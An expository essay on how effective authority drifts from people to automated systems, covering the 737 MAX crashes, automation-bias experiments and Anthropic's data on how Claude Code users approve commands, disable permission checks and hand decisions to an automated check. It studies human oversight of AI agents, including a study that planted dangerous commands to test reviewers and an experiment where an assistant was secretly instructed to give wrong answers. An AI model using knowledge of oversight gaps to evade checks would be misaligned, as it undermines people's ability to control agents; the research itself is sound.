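The Lion Air flight took off at 06:20 with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Soon after the crew retracted the flaps, software began moving the tail to push the nose down. It stopped when they extended the flaps again and resumed when they retracted them. The captain pressed a switch on his control column to bring the nose back up, but the software could start again five seconds after each correction. He countered it more than 20 times. About a minute before the crash, he handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea just before 06:32.

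After that crash Boeing sent airlines a bulletin reminding pilots how to cut off electric power to the tail. The Ethiopian crew knew of it. Their flight took off at 08:38, and MCAS first moved the tail at 08:40. Within 35 seconds the first officer called for the cut-off. The pilots then had to turn the tail back with a hand wheel, but the engines were still near take-off power and the aircraft was going too fast for them to do it. They apparently restored the electric power at about 08:43 so they could move the tail with the switches. MCAS moved the tail once more, and the aircraft crashed less than a minute later.

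MCAS controlled the tail very effectively, but it fails Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent in the same way the old thermostat did when the radiators were closed. When the sensor worked, lowering the nose lowered the reading and the software stopped. When the sensor was faulty, the reading stayed high whatever the aircraft did, so the software kept pushing the nose down.

Boeing's engineers pass the test, because when flight trials showed that the aircraft also needed help at lower speeds, they raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail at once from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The captain passes too, since he answered every movement he felt. So there were agents on both sides of the struggle, but the engineers had finished their part years before and could not see that its effects had changed. Boeing also had a goal that no pilot shared, which was to let airlines move their crews from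 the older 737 to the MAX without expensive simulator training. A new system in the manual would have made skipping that training harder to justify.

The captain had formal authority over the aircraft, as on earlier 737s, and the same pilot qualification covered both, but effective authority over the tail had changed. This fits the definition of authority drift, though the change was not gradual and no pilot had got into the habit of deferring. The manufacturer made the change during design, and a regulator approved it without requiring anyone to tell the pilots. Mode confusion, by contrast, usually involves a rule that pilots could have looked up.

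The pilots did have an override, which was to cut off power to the tail. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flying the same aircraft with the same fault did this with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. But a crew first had to recognise the problem while the control column shook and other warnings showed that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. In 2019 the NTSB noted that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail movement alone, without the alarms that a failed sensor would also set off.

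Before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle became too steep, and never to move the tail farther than a pilot could counter with the control column. Pilots also had to train for it in a simulator. To override the software, a crew had needed to know about it and be able to overpower it, and these changes made both possible.

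### Who takes the blame

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that human operators can protect the reputation of a complex automated system in a similar way. When the system fails, the blame tends to fall on the operator nearest to it, even if that person had little control over what it did. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

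A case fits the claim only if the person had little control and took more than a fair share of the blame.

On the *Royal Majesty*, the second officer comes closest to being a crumple zone, but at most a partial one. He had been aboard for less than six weeks, and his equipment training was three weeks of watching and helping colleagues during routine sailing. The company let him go after the accident. But he had more control than a person in that role has under the theory. He could have set the radar to a longer range, walked to the Loran-C receiver, or told the master the truth about the buoy. The official finding also spread responsibility widely, listing the officers' reliance on automation first but including the company's training and the design of the equipment in the same sentence.

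At Überlingen, the controller's case fits better. He could not see the TCAS instructions the crews were receiving, and he was doing several people's jobs, an arrangement his superiors accepted. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed him. The official responses, however, placed much of the formal responsibility on people above him. The BFU named his late instruction as an immediate cause, alongside the Tupolev crew's decision to go on descending, but it also blamed his company's management and the international rules. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of the company's employees, including managers, over the deaths.

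After the 737 MAX crashes, the pilots served as a crumple zone, absorbing blame for Boeing, but only at first. Boeing's chief executive said the crews had not completely followed the procedures, and a US congressman suggested that pilots trained in America would have coped. As the history of MCAS came out, the blame moved to the company, which agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. The argument over the pilots has not quite ended. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, the NTSB accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down but complained that the report included too little about how the crew had handled the aircraft.

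Something like a second crumple zone may have formed inside Boeing. US prosecutors charged only one individual, a former test pilot who had dealt with the FAA about the training and manuals. He had not designed MCAS or decided how many sensors it should use. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

Elish's idea seems to predict the first reaction to a failure better than the final one. A long investigation gives people time to find the decisions made in offices, but usually only very serious accidents get one. Official reports are also a weak test of the theory, since some investigators can't assign blame. German law, for example, forbids the BFU to do so. The theory may well hold more often for small failures that only an employer investigates, because the employer has little reason to look beyond the person on duty.

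### Hindsight and missing cases

The *Royal Majesty* had a printer on the back wall of the bridge that logged the course from the GPS data. From shortly after Bermuda until the ship reached Boston, it printed courses of 197 and 000 degrees, although the ship was heading steadily at about 336 until it grounded. The log was routine, and nobody on the voyage had any reason to read it. In the investigators' table it looks like an alarm that everyone ignored for a day and a half, because readers of the report already know that the ship grounded.

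A timeline has a similar effect. The one for Überlingen puts the two cockpits side by side, so a reader sees that both aircraft are descending. Nobody involved could see that in time. The Tupolev's crew didn't know what TCAS had told the Boeing, and the controller's radar picture didn't show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. Johnson's *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) includes a more detailed timeline, drawn from the points of view of each crew and the controller. This is a better way to judge whether a decision was sensible, though the person drawing the timeline still knows which details will matter.

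Hindsight is particularly misleading about drift. Once a ship is aground, every check that its officers skipped looks like a step in a decline. The same officers may have saved time by skipping the same checks on dozens of voyages when the GPS was right. Investigators chose the three cases because they ended in accidents, so the cases can't show how often such habits lead to one.

Near misses fill a little of the gap. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft came within a few hundred feet of each other after one crew followed its TCAS command and the other followed a controller's mistaken instruction. About 100 people were injured, but nobody died. Anyone who studied the incident could see the conflict between the rules, but ICAO had not yet changed its procedures when the same conflict arose at Überlingen 17 months later. The Lion Air flight that landed safely with a faulty sensor had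 even less effect. Its captain reported some of the symptoms, but not that the control column had been shaking or that he had cut off power to the tail, and the airline sent the aircraft out again the next morning.

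## Experiments on how far people defer to machines

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* trusted a wrong position, and investigators can't tell how many other officers would have done the same. An experimenter can build a deliberate mistake into a machine, show it to dozens of people, and compare their decisions with those of people who have no machine. The participants keep the formal authority to decide, so if their decisions follow the machine's mistake, effective authority has moved to the machine. But experiments rarely last more than a few hours, so they can measure how readily people defer on one day but not how deference grows over the years.

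### Who asks the questions

A diagnostic program can direct its user before it gives any answer. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, describes a hypothetical expert program that prompts the user to take measurements, then gives a diagnosis that the user may accept or reject. Woods argues that the user is responsible for the outcome but can't easily tell a good diagnosis from a bad one, and so may end up rejecting or accepting every diagnosis. By contrast, someone who refers a problem to a human specialist usually passes on the responsibility together with the decision.

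Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, watched technicians find faults in electromechanical equipment using a program that told them what to test and had them report the results. This worked well only while nothing unexpected happened. If a technician misunderstood an instruction or entered a wrong result, the program could keep looking for the wrong fault. Technicians who kept their own idea of the problem and steered the program did better than those who only supplied data. The active technicians may also have known more, which could explain part of the difference.

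The designers intended the program to frame the problem and the technicians to carry out its tests. In practice, the technicians had to do some of the framing themselves to get a correct diagnosis.

### The effect of a first suggestion

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested framing more directly. They asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather and gave each one of three versions of a planning program. Ten pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also showed them a suggested route at the start.

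In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way and all 30 pilots went north of it. In each of the two groups that could get a route from the computer, nine of the ten pilots took the one it proposed. Only two of the ten pilots who drew their own route chose the same one, and most of the other eight stayed further from the storm. They had to choose each leg separately, so they zoomed in on the point where the direct route passed close to the storm, which led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Pilots who saw a finished route on a national map mostly checked that it looked clear. Either choice was reasonable, but the computer influenced which risks the pilots considered.

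This influence was more dangerous in the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The program treated the forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. Four of the ten pilots who saw this suggestion at the start chose it, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and one of the ten who drew their own. These groups are so small that a gap as large as four against one would occur about 30% of the time even if the version of the program made no difference.

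The pilots' behavior before choosing is more informative. Nine of the ten who were given the eastern route also worked out a different kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several then noticed moderate turbulence on the western route, rejected it for that one fault, and returned to the computer's suggestion without examining that as closely. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The pilots worked hard, but they treated the suggestion as the route to fly unless they found something better.

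This is a different failure from clicking "approve" without looking, and it would be harder to find in a record of the pilots' work. Taking the suggestions away also caused problems. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose a southern detour that used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer than the northern one, and three of the group had never looked at the winds. Layton and colleagues propose that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. The computer would still frame much of the decision, but the pilot would choose more deliberately.

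### Missed events and wrong advice

Researchers divide the errors that automation bias causes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's wrong advice despite having better information available.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's *Automation* describes in detail such an experiment with 80 students, who kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an aid that announced each event and said what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

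Over 100 events, the aid failed to give a needed alert six times and gave wrong advice six times. The averages below are calculated from the figures in Skitka's report.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 94% | 82% |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 59% | 97% |
| 6 on which the aid gave wrong advice | 35% | No advice to follow |
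| All 100 | 89% | 84% |

Students with the aid did better overall, although they did much worse on the twelve events it got wrong. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the other events and about six fewer on those twelve. They came out ahead if all mistakes mattered equally, but they would have been better off without the aid if a mistake on one of those twelve events did twice as much harm as a mistake on any other. In a real cockpit, the events that a computer fails to recognise may well be more dangerous.

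The students deferred to the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. So people can doubt a machine in general and still not check it in a particular case, especially while another task needs their attention. This reduced monitoring is usually called *complacency*. According to a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it.

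Of the five decisions, the decision to check changed most. The students with an aid stopped looking at the gauges, even though they had the information, were allowed to ignore the aid and could have seen that it was wrong, since students without an aid caught nearly everything.

### Recruiters with a better machine

The economic models predict that people will check less when the machine is better. Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged the applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he could compare each judgement with a real score. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

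Each recruiter was randomly assigned to receive AI recommendations that were always right, right about 85% of the time, or right about 75% of the time, or to receive none at all. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They practiced on 12 applications, and the main results come from the other 32.

Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate followed it more often, spent less time on each application and judged less accurately than those whose AI was 75% accurate. The difference in the recruiters' accuracy was statistically clear on a ten-point scale that took their confidence into account, but weaker when Dell'Acqua counted only right and wrong decisions. Recruiters with either AI did better on average than those without one.

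That last finding doesn't fit his model's assumption that checking always reveals the truth. In the experiment, no amount of reading could reveal exactly how good an applicant was at mathematics, so even an imperfect AI added useful information.

Most of the weaker AI's advantage came from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to overrule its advice and did better when they did. But with the AI that was always right, they did worse than less experienced colleagues, because overruling it could only introduce mistakes. Their willingness to check therefore depended partly on habit, not only on how reliable the AI was.

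### A dangerous command among routine requests

Programmers who use AI agents often have to approve each command before the software runs it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled test of how well people review these commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

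143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%).

This is close to the test proposed earlier for the analyst, giving her a report with a serious mistake in it. By that test, most testers had formal authority to stop the agent but exercised no control at this step.

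Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product, which replaced most of these approval requests with the automated check. It therefore had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command couldn't damage anything they cared about. A programmer might look harder at a command that could delete her own work, so 13.6% is probably not a good estimate for her.

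The fall during a session is plausible, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points. Unless the command's timing was random, testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who approved things quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the timing.

Even so, human testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone. Human approval therefore added almost nothing for obviously destructive commands. The study didn't test commands that are harmless in general but wrong for a particular user's purpose, where human approval should help more.

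### Wrong answers from language models

Language models can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer, which an alarm or a score can't. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people respond, using puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

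In three experiments with 1,372 participants, people solving puzzles could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give correct answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others. People consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when its answers were right, and about 15 points less accurate when they were wrong. Access to the assistant also increased people's confidence, even though some of its answers were wrong.

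Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a tool, such as a calculator, for part of one's own reasoning. People performed better when they were paid for correct answers and told how they had done, but wrong answers from the AI still lowered their performance.

Only a small payment was at stake in the puzzles. Professionals have more reason to be careful, but two other experiments suggest that they also follow wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose, with suggestions from a language model. The researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six suggestions shown to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others.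 All 44 had taken a course on using AI, so general training was not enough to prevent this.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied 758 management consultants. They designed one task, advising a company on the basis of a spreadsheet and interviews, so that the language model GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants who used the model on this task were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. On other tasks, which the model could do well, it made consultants faster and improved their work. The same software could therefore help or hinder the same consultant within a day, and she had no reliable way to tell which kind of task she was doing.

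In these experiments, participants made the final choice, but the model often supplied both the answer and the reasons for it. Someone who checks only whether those reasons sound right may also be relying on the model for the standard by which they judge the answer. Models have improved greatly since the consultants' experiment and now make fewer mistakes on similar tasks. As a result, people accept wrong answers less often, but they may also become less likely to check for errors.

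### The feeling of being in control

People can lose effective authority without feeling that anything has changed, so some researchers separately measure how much control people feel they have. They can ask for a rating from 1 to 10, but people may report what they think they ought to feel. A less direct measure is *intentional binding*, the tendency to judge the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was.

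Suppose a pilot presses a button and a message confirms the result half a second later. She might estimate the delay at 0.4 seconds if she decided on the action herself, but 0.5 seconds if the computer decided. The shorter estimate suggests a stronger sense of having caused the result, even if she has never thought about it.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used this measure in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Their participants supervised a simulated aircraft and had to avoid conflicts with other traffic, while the share of the work done by the autopilot varied. As the level of automation rose, binding weakened and participants reported feeling less in control. This agreement between the two measures makes it less likely that the ratings merely reflected what participants thought the experimenters wanted.

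Binding may measure more than agency. The psychologist Marc Buehner found that people also judged the delay as shorter when a machine pressed the button, though by less than when they pressed it themselves. Part of the effect may come from knowing that one event caused the other.

Berberian and colleagues changed the level of automation openly, so participants had a difference to notice. In authority drift, the level of automation stays the same and the person keeps pressing the same button. Nobody knows whether her sense of agency would weaken as she came to rely on the machine's judgement. It might stay strong, because she still performs the action that causes the result. Shaw and Nave's finding about confidence gives some reason to expect that people won't feel their reliance growing.

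### People who reject good advice

In other experiments, people defer too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and let them choose whether their payment would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants forgave the person's errors more easily than the model's. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

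These experiments differ from Skitka's in ways that probably matter. Participants saw how the forecasts turned out, and they usually chose a forecaster once, before the work began. Skitka's students had to decide at every event in the flight task whether to look at a gauge, while a second task kept them busy. People may be quick to reject a machine after seeing it make a mistake but slow to check it when its mistakes are hidden. The same person can do both, and neither reaction matches the machine's reliability.

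*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. It made little difference whether they could adjust them a lot or only slightly. This is a useful remedy for an employer whose staff ignore a good model. But a designer could also offer a minor adjustment to make people feel in charge when the model determines nearly all of the result.

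The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to fall short of the better one in tasks that involved making decisions, while creating content showed much more promise. Combinations tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better.

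Deference doesn't explain all of this loss. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70%. If she always deferred, the pair would also be right 90% of the time. If the pair is right only 80% of the time, she must have overruled the AI in some cases where it was right. So the analysis is evidence against the idea that people simply follow machines blindly or simply ignore them. More often, they seem to be poor at telling which cases need their own judgement.

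The experiments in that analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they mostly tested systems that made predictions rather than agents that carry out long tasks. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, also note that research on modern AI workplaces remains limited. An agent that works for hours gives its user many more things to check than a single forecast does, which probably makes deference the more common error, though few experiments have compared the two.

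### What makes people check

Skitka tested the most obvious remedies on 144 students, using the same flight task with an aid. Some worked alone and others in pairs. Some were told they must verify the aid's advice, and for half of them the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every recommendation. None of these measures significantly reduced errors of either kind.

The co-pilots in this experiment had arithmetic problems to solve and only a general duty to watch the same display, whereas the airline procedure for setting an altitude gives the second pilot a specific check to make. What Hutchins found in cockpits therefore doesn't guarantee that a second person would help in this experiment.

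Teaching some students about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them did help. On average, they followed 2.6 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.8 for students given ordinary instructions. But they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to report. This makes sense, because wrong advice gives a trained person something to check, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid misses an event.

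Attempts to reduce errors by making people accountable have had mixed results. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors if they expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect when they tried to make airline pilots accountable in simulated flights, although pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Perhaps professionals bring their own sense of responsibility to the work, and an experimenter's instructions add little to it. Careful pilots may also be more likely to say they feel accountable, in which case the feeling need not be the cause.

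Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing information that would have supported their decisions but was not there. An employer who asks staff whether they checked the machine may therefore get sincere but wrong answers.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 participants choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted wrong advice less often when they had to answer first, wait for the advice or ask to see it than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. But they liked the most effective versions of the task least, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

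Having people answer before they see the machine's answer protects how they frame the problem as well as how they check the machine's work, because they form their own view first. This would help the radiologist who complained that the AI had biased her reading from the start. But it uses up much of the time the machine was meant to save, so an organisation would probably use it only for important decisions or a sample of routine ones.

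### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The requirement was originally set to start on 2 August 2026. Under a postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, it starts by 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and by 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

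The right to override a system gives people formal authority. Participants in every experiment described here had that authority, but it was rarely enough to make them catch the machine's mistakes. The duty concerning automation bias has better support. Teaching students about the bias reduced their commission errors by about a third, but it did not reduce their omission errors. A recruiter who knows about automation bias may question a strange recommendation but never see the good applicants whom the software left off the list.

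For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 goes further and generally requires two people to verify a match separately. The separation is important because Skitka's pairs shared one display and did no better than individuals. Even two people checking independently can still miss most errors. If each caught 13.6%, as the testers did with dangerous commands, and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch about 25%.

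Article 14 doesn't specify what proportion of errors an overseer has to catch. A bank could measure what proportion its loan officers do catch by occasionally planting a known mistake among the AI's recommendations and recording whether the officer notices. It would have to correct the case before any customer was affected, and vary the mistakes so that staff didn't learn to look for only one kind. Some of the tests should omit a good option or a warning, because an officer who catches every wrong recommendation may still not notice what the software left out.

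## Records of people working with AI agents

Experimenters plant a few mistakes to see how people respond, while a company that runs an AI agent has records of ordinary work, with every instruction, action and refusal in order. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. To protect users' privacy, the company has a model read the transcripts and publishes only overall results. These results cover far more people than any experiment, but each figure depends on how the company chose to turn conversations into numbers.

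### Counting who decides

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model analyzed each session's transcript in three steps.

1. It listed all the meaningful decisions.
2. It sorted them into planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.
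3. It attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions in a session.

Suppose a shop owner asks Claude for a program that emails customers whose orders are late. She decides that the shop will send emails, that "late" means three days, and that the program is finished when a test message arrives. Claude decides to read the orders from her spreadsheet instead of the shop's website, so she makes three of the four planning decisions, or 75%. She also writes the subject line, while Claude picks the programming language, the mail service, the file layout and the commands, so she makes one of the five execution decisions, or 20%. These percentages are fairly typical of users.

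The choice of the spreadsheet may matter most, although it has the same weight in the count as any other planning decision. If she updates the spreadsheet only at weekends, some customers will get an apology for an order that has already arrived.

These figures also make it hard to see who framed the options. If Claude had offered her two, three or five days as definitions of "late" and she had picked three, a reader of the transcript could reasonably credit her with the decision, although Claude had drawn up the list. "Planning" here combines setting the goal, framing the options and choosing, so a user could make 70% of the planning decisions and still choose mostly among options that Claude supplied. Ru makes a similar point about counting how often people use AI. Two people may each use it ten times, one to polish the wording and the other to produce the central argument.

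Anthropic checked its classifiers against automatic records and against a stronger model, whose classifications matched theirs on most sessions. Automatic records can confirm that some code changed, but not whose idea it was, and a second model may misclassify a session in the same way as the first. Anthropic says the sessions may be too long and complex for people to check a sample reliably. If so, even a careful observer with the whole transcript may be unable to tell who made the decisions.

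### What experts hand over

The model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts do different work, which explains some of this gap. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the family of models, Anthropic found that each step up the scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, which is still a real difference but much smaller than in the raw figures.

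The people who knew most about a task handed over more work at a time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, the owner defers when she hasn't found out the answer herself. The two are consistent if experts delegate the execution but keep the planning and the ability to check the work. One of Anthropic's examples is an accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce, and who notices the unusual month-end case it gets wrong. She can't judge the code, but she can judge whether it reconciles the accounts correctly.

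Users rated as novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. A session counts as a verified success if the model classifies it as having given the user what they wanted and there is also firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. When sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of them with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

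These results are partly circular. The model inferred expertise from how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. To some extent, then, the study found that people who direct and check an agent well get better results from it. The study is weaker evidence that knowing a subject is enough to keep someone in charge.

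An average over seven months can't reveal authority drift either. To detect it, one would want to compare the same users' planning share at the beginning and at the end. Anthropic proposes watching for whether expertise begins to matter less for success, which would suggest that the models were supplying the judgement that users now bring. Users would still be typing the instructions, so the formal arrangement would be unchanged.

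The study also left out sessions in which an agent runs without anyone conversing with it, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. People probably make fewer decisions in those sessions, at least once the agent has started, so the figures of 70% and 20% describe the work in which users are most involved.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

In an earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company looked at how people supervise the agent as they get used to it. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user told it to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions in more than 40%. Taken alone, this looks like drift. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more.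 Those with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. A newcomer who approves every action in advance rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it resembles how the railway signallers left most routes to the software but acted before it did when they had information it lacked. A user who turns off step-by-step approval knows she has done so, which makes her choice closer to open delegation than to drift.

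The two trends may not describe the same people. If half of the experienced users approved everything automatically and never interrupted, while the other half approved each step by hand and interrupted in 18% of turns, the averages would be 50% automatic approval and 9% interruption. Nobody would then be supervising in the way Anthropic describes. The interruption rate in automatically approved sessions alone would show whether the same people do both.

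Turns vary in how much work they contain, so experienced users can interrupt a larger share of turns without interrupting more often per action. If a newcomer's turn contains ten actions, interrupting 5% of turns means five interruptions per 1,000 actions. If an experienced user's turn contains 20, interrupting 9% of turns means 4.5. The real difference in turn length is probably smaller, but the later study found longer chains of actions for more expert users.

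Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in about 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to go on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everybody else, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. The logs don't show whether that is enough, because they don't record mistakes that nobody noticed.

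These experienced users may also be atypical. The comparison included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have trusted it more from the start, in which case their habits are weak evidence of how an ordinary user's habits will change.

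Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The economic models predict this pattern when a machine improves and nobody's rights change. The change was probably good for the staff, as it was for the bakery owner when she was right about her assistant.

The agent also helps supervise the work by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, accounting for 35% of stops, was to present a choice between approaches. The user makes that choice, but Claude has already decided that it was worth asking about and which approaches to list. Only 11% of its stops were requests for approval.

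A good question at the right moment can give a user more effective authority than 50 requests to approve routine steps, because she can use her own knowledge to answer it. But she may come to rely on being asked, which is risky because an agent asks when it is uncertain and so doesn't ask about mistakes it makes confidently. The aid in Skitka's experiments similarly gave no alert for the events it missed.

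### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how Claude Code's users responded when it asked for permission. They approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

The first figure doesn't by itself show how carefully users review commands. Suppose three commands in every 100 should be refused. A user who reads each one carefully will refuse those three, while a user who refuses three at random will let nearly all the bad ones through, yet both will have approved 97%. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many people were approving them by reflex. The experiment with planted commands gives some support to that suspicion.

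The second figure rules out the explanation that users simply accept whatever Claude proposes. A plan usually arrives before the work begins and concerns what the user wants, which she knows better than Claude does. A request to run a command interrupts her, and she may not understand the command. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for a different one, so 39% isn't the rate at which users caught errors. Still, the contrast fits well with the decision counts, which show that people kept more say over what to do than over how to do it.

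Many users had also arranged not to be asked. The figures describe Claude Code's users as of June 2026.

| What users had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Switched off permission checks at some point, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Started a session with permission checks switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |

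About 5% of users had allowed every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Another 43% had allowed any command that runs a program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. If these are shares of all active command-line users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost any command. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

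Such a rule lies somewhere between open delegation and drift. A user may allow Python because she is tired of approving the same test 20 times a day, but this also allows any Python program the agent writes, including one that deletes her files. She chose to give the permission but may not realize how much it covers.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its subscriptions for individuals and teams. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. It is meant to block anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own working environment. After a block, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking permission. Users who had already set a different default kept it, and large business customers could opt in. In October,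 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on some of the same subscriptions.

The software's settings had required users to decide on each command, but users approved nearly all of them or arranged not to be asked. Anthropic then assigned the decision to the automated check, which brought formal authority closer to what people were already doing. The change removed a mismatch of the kind Flemisch and colleagues describe, in which a person is responsible for a check she hardly performs. The rule change after Überlingen, by contrast, settled a conflict between instructions.

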